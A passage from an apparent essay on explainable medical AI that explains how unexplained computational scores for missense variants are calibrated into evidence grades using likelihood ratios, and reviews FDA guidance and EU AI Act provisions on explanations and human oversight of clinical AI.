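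*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that designers have reason to build interpretable systems if clinicians prefer them to more accurate black boxes. An accurate model does no good if nobody uses it. But in one trial, clinicians preferred written explanations to heat maps even though the written explanations misled them more, so their preferences are a poor guide to which explanations deserve trust.

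On balance, tested performance is the better basis for deciding whether a hospital should use a model and for which patients. Explanations can help, but only if they are faithful and someone can act on them, such as a patient who can correct her record or a doctor who knows that a lab value is misleading.

### How clinical genetics uses unexplained scores

In clinical genetics, a score can count as evidence without an explanation. A missense variant changes one amino acid in a protein. Many of these variants are harmless, so laboratories combine several kinds of evidence, such as whether affected relatives also carry the variant, to decide whether a patient's variant causes disease. Two American professional bodies published guidelines in 2015 that grade evidence of harm as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. Under those guidelines, a computer prediction could count only as supporting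 evidence, the lowest grade.

In 2022, Pejaver and colleagues worked out how much more the predictions could be worth. Their paper, *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations for PP3/BP4 criteria*, set recommendations for ClinGen, a US programme that develops standards for this work. They took variants that experts had already classified as pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign, and left out those used to train the tools. For each score, they compared how common nearby scores were in the two groups:

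likelihood ratio = share of pathogenic variants with similar scores / share of benign variants with similar scores

The ratio then updates the chance that a variant is pathogenic:

odds after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio

An estimated 4.41 percent of rare missense variants are pathogenic, which gives starting odds of 0.046. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 known pathogenic variants and 1,000 known benign ones, and 60 of the pathogenic variants and 20 of the benign ones score close to 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3, which raises the odds to 0.138, or a probability of 12 percent. A patient's rare variant with this score is therefore still probably harmless. In the test set, three quarters of the variants near this score are pathogenic, because half of the whole set is pathogenic.

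The table shows the ratio each level requires and the scores that reach it with REVEL, a tool that combines 13 others. The probability is what the minimum ratio would give with no other evidence.

| Strength of evidence | Minimum likelihood ratio | Probability of being pathogenic | REVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.4 | 10% | 0.644 to 0.773 |
| Moderate | 5.8 | 21% | 0.773 to 0.932 |
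| Strong | 33.5 | 61% | 0.932 or higher |
| Very strong | 1,124 | 98% | Not reached |

Each ratio is the square root of the one below it in the table. To guard against small samples, Pejaver and colleagues counted a score as reaching a level only if the lower end of its confidence interval did.

A strong score alone is not enough to call a variant "likely pathogenic", which usually requires a 90 percent probability that the variant is pathogenic. A laboratory can reach that threshold by adding one independent piece of moderate evidence, because the ratios for the strong and moderate evidence multiply to 194.

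In 2025, Bergquist and colleagues applied the same method to three newer tools, including the neural networks AlphaMissense and ESM1b. All three reached the strong level for some variants. A laboratory can therefore give considerable weight to a neural network's score without knowing which features of the protein produced it.

Calibration thresholds come from variants in many genes, and Tejura and colleagues found in 2024 that this can hide large differences in how well a tool performs from gene to gene. A score of 0.95 may be strong evidence on average but much weaker evidence in the gene relevant to a particular family. Many genes have too few known variants to be calibrated separately.

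A faithful explanation could help prevent double counting. Laboratories can count a variant's location in a critical part of a protein as evidence separate from the model's score. If the score is high because of that location, counting both uses the same fact twice. Pejaver and colleagues address this with a general rule that the two together can count as no more than strong evidence. An explanation that showed how much the location contributed to a particular variant's score could allow a more precise limit.

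An explanation can also suggest an experiment. If a DNA model predicts that a variant is harmful and the attribution highlights a site where the cell cuts and joins RNA, the laboratory can check the patient's RNA for the predicted fault. The result would be independent evidence, even if the attribution was right only by chance.

The same arithmetic could apply to explanations of medical images. In the example with 100 patients, sensible explanations accompanied 90 percent of right predictions and 30 percent of wrong ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 3, which would count as supporting evidence in genetics. Researchers could measure this ratio for a real heat map on cases with known answers. They would need to repeat the measurement at each hospital because radiographs, unlike DNA bases, vary from one hospital to another.

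### What regulators require

US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One of the four conditions is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. To meet this condition, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the method and its training data in plain language, report validation results, and tell the clinician about anything missing from the patient's record. These recommendations are not binding. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because clinicians wouldn't have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

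Software that analyses medical images or genetic sequences cannot qualify for the exemption, however well it explains its output, because another condition excludes it. Software that suggests treatments from a file of a patient's variants is also a device. The condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation therefore matters mainly for software that works from patient records and reports.

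The FDA comes closest to asking for faithfulness in one of its examples. A program reads a patient's records, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The FDA considers it a device partly because clinicians can't find out "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A list of sensible variables that the program never used would not meet that description. However, the FDA doesn't set a test for whether the listed variables influenced the program's recommendations.

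In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles for AI that is regulated as a medical device. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* calls it valuable to explain how a device reaches its output "when this information is available and easily understood". It also recommends disclosing performance, known biases and gaps in the data. The regulators offer these principles as good practice to consider, and don't mention checking explanations against the model.

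Most of the binding duties for medical AI in the European Union's AI Act do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July.

| Provision | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, including medical devices |
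| Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system and override it | The same dates |
| Article 86 | People can ask for an explanation of certain decisions | 2 August 2026 |

Articles 13 and 14 cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Products already on sale when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules for medical devices could change again, since the European Commission (2025) has proposed amending the list in Annex I.

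*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires instructions that state a system's accuracy and limitations. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider could apparently sell a system that doesn't explain individual predictions. Under *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on that output. A misleading heat map could defeat both aims, but the article doesn't require anyone to test the tools.

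The right to an explanation in *Article 86* applies only to systems listed in Annex III, and only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person believes have harmed their health, safety or rights. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, but a network that reads chest radiographs is normally classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, which comes under Annex I. Most patients whose scans go through such a network would therefore have no right to an explanation under this article.

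A law firm's note, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone, which include Article 86, apply from 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so it is also unclear how much people can use the Article 86 right before December 2027.

When someone exercises the right to an explanation, the hospital or other user of the system must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital might meet this requirement by explaining that a triage score counted for half of the decision, even if it does not know what produced the score.

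None of these texts explicitly requires explanations to be faithful to the model, but Article 13 does require the instructions for use to be correct. If a provider claims in its instructions that a heat map shows what the network relied on, a regulator could arguably ask for proof. A deletion test that uses random-order deletion as a baseline would be a reasonable start.
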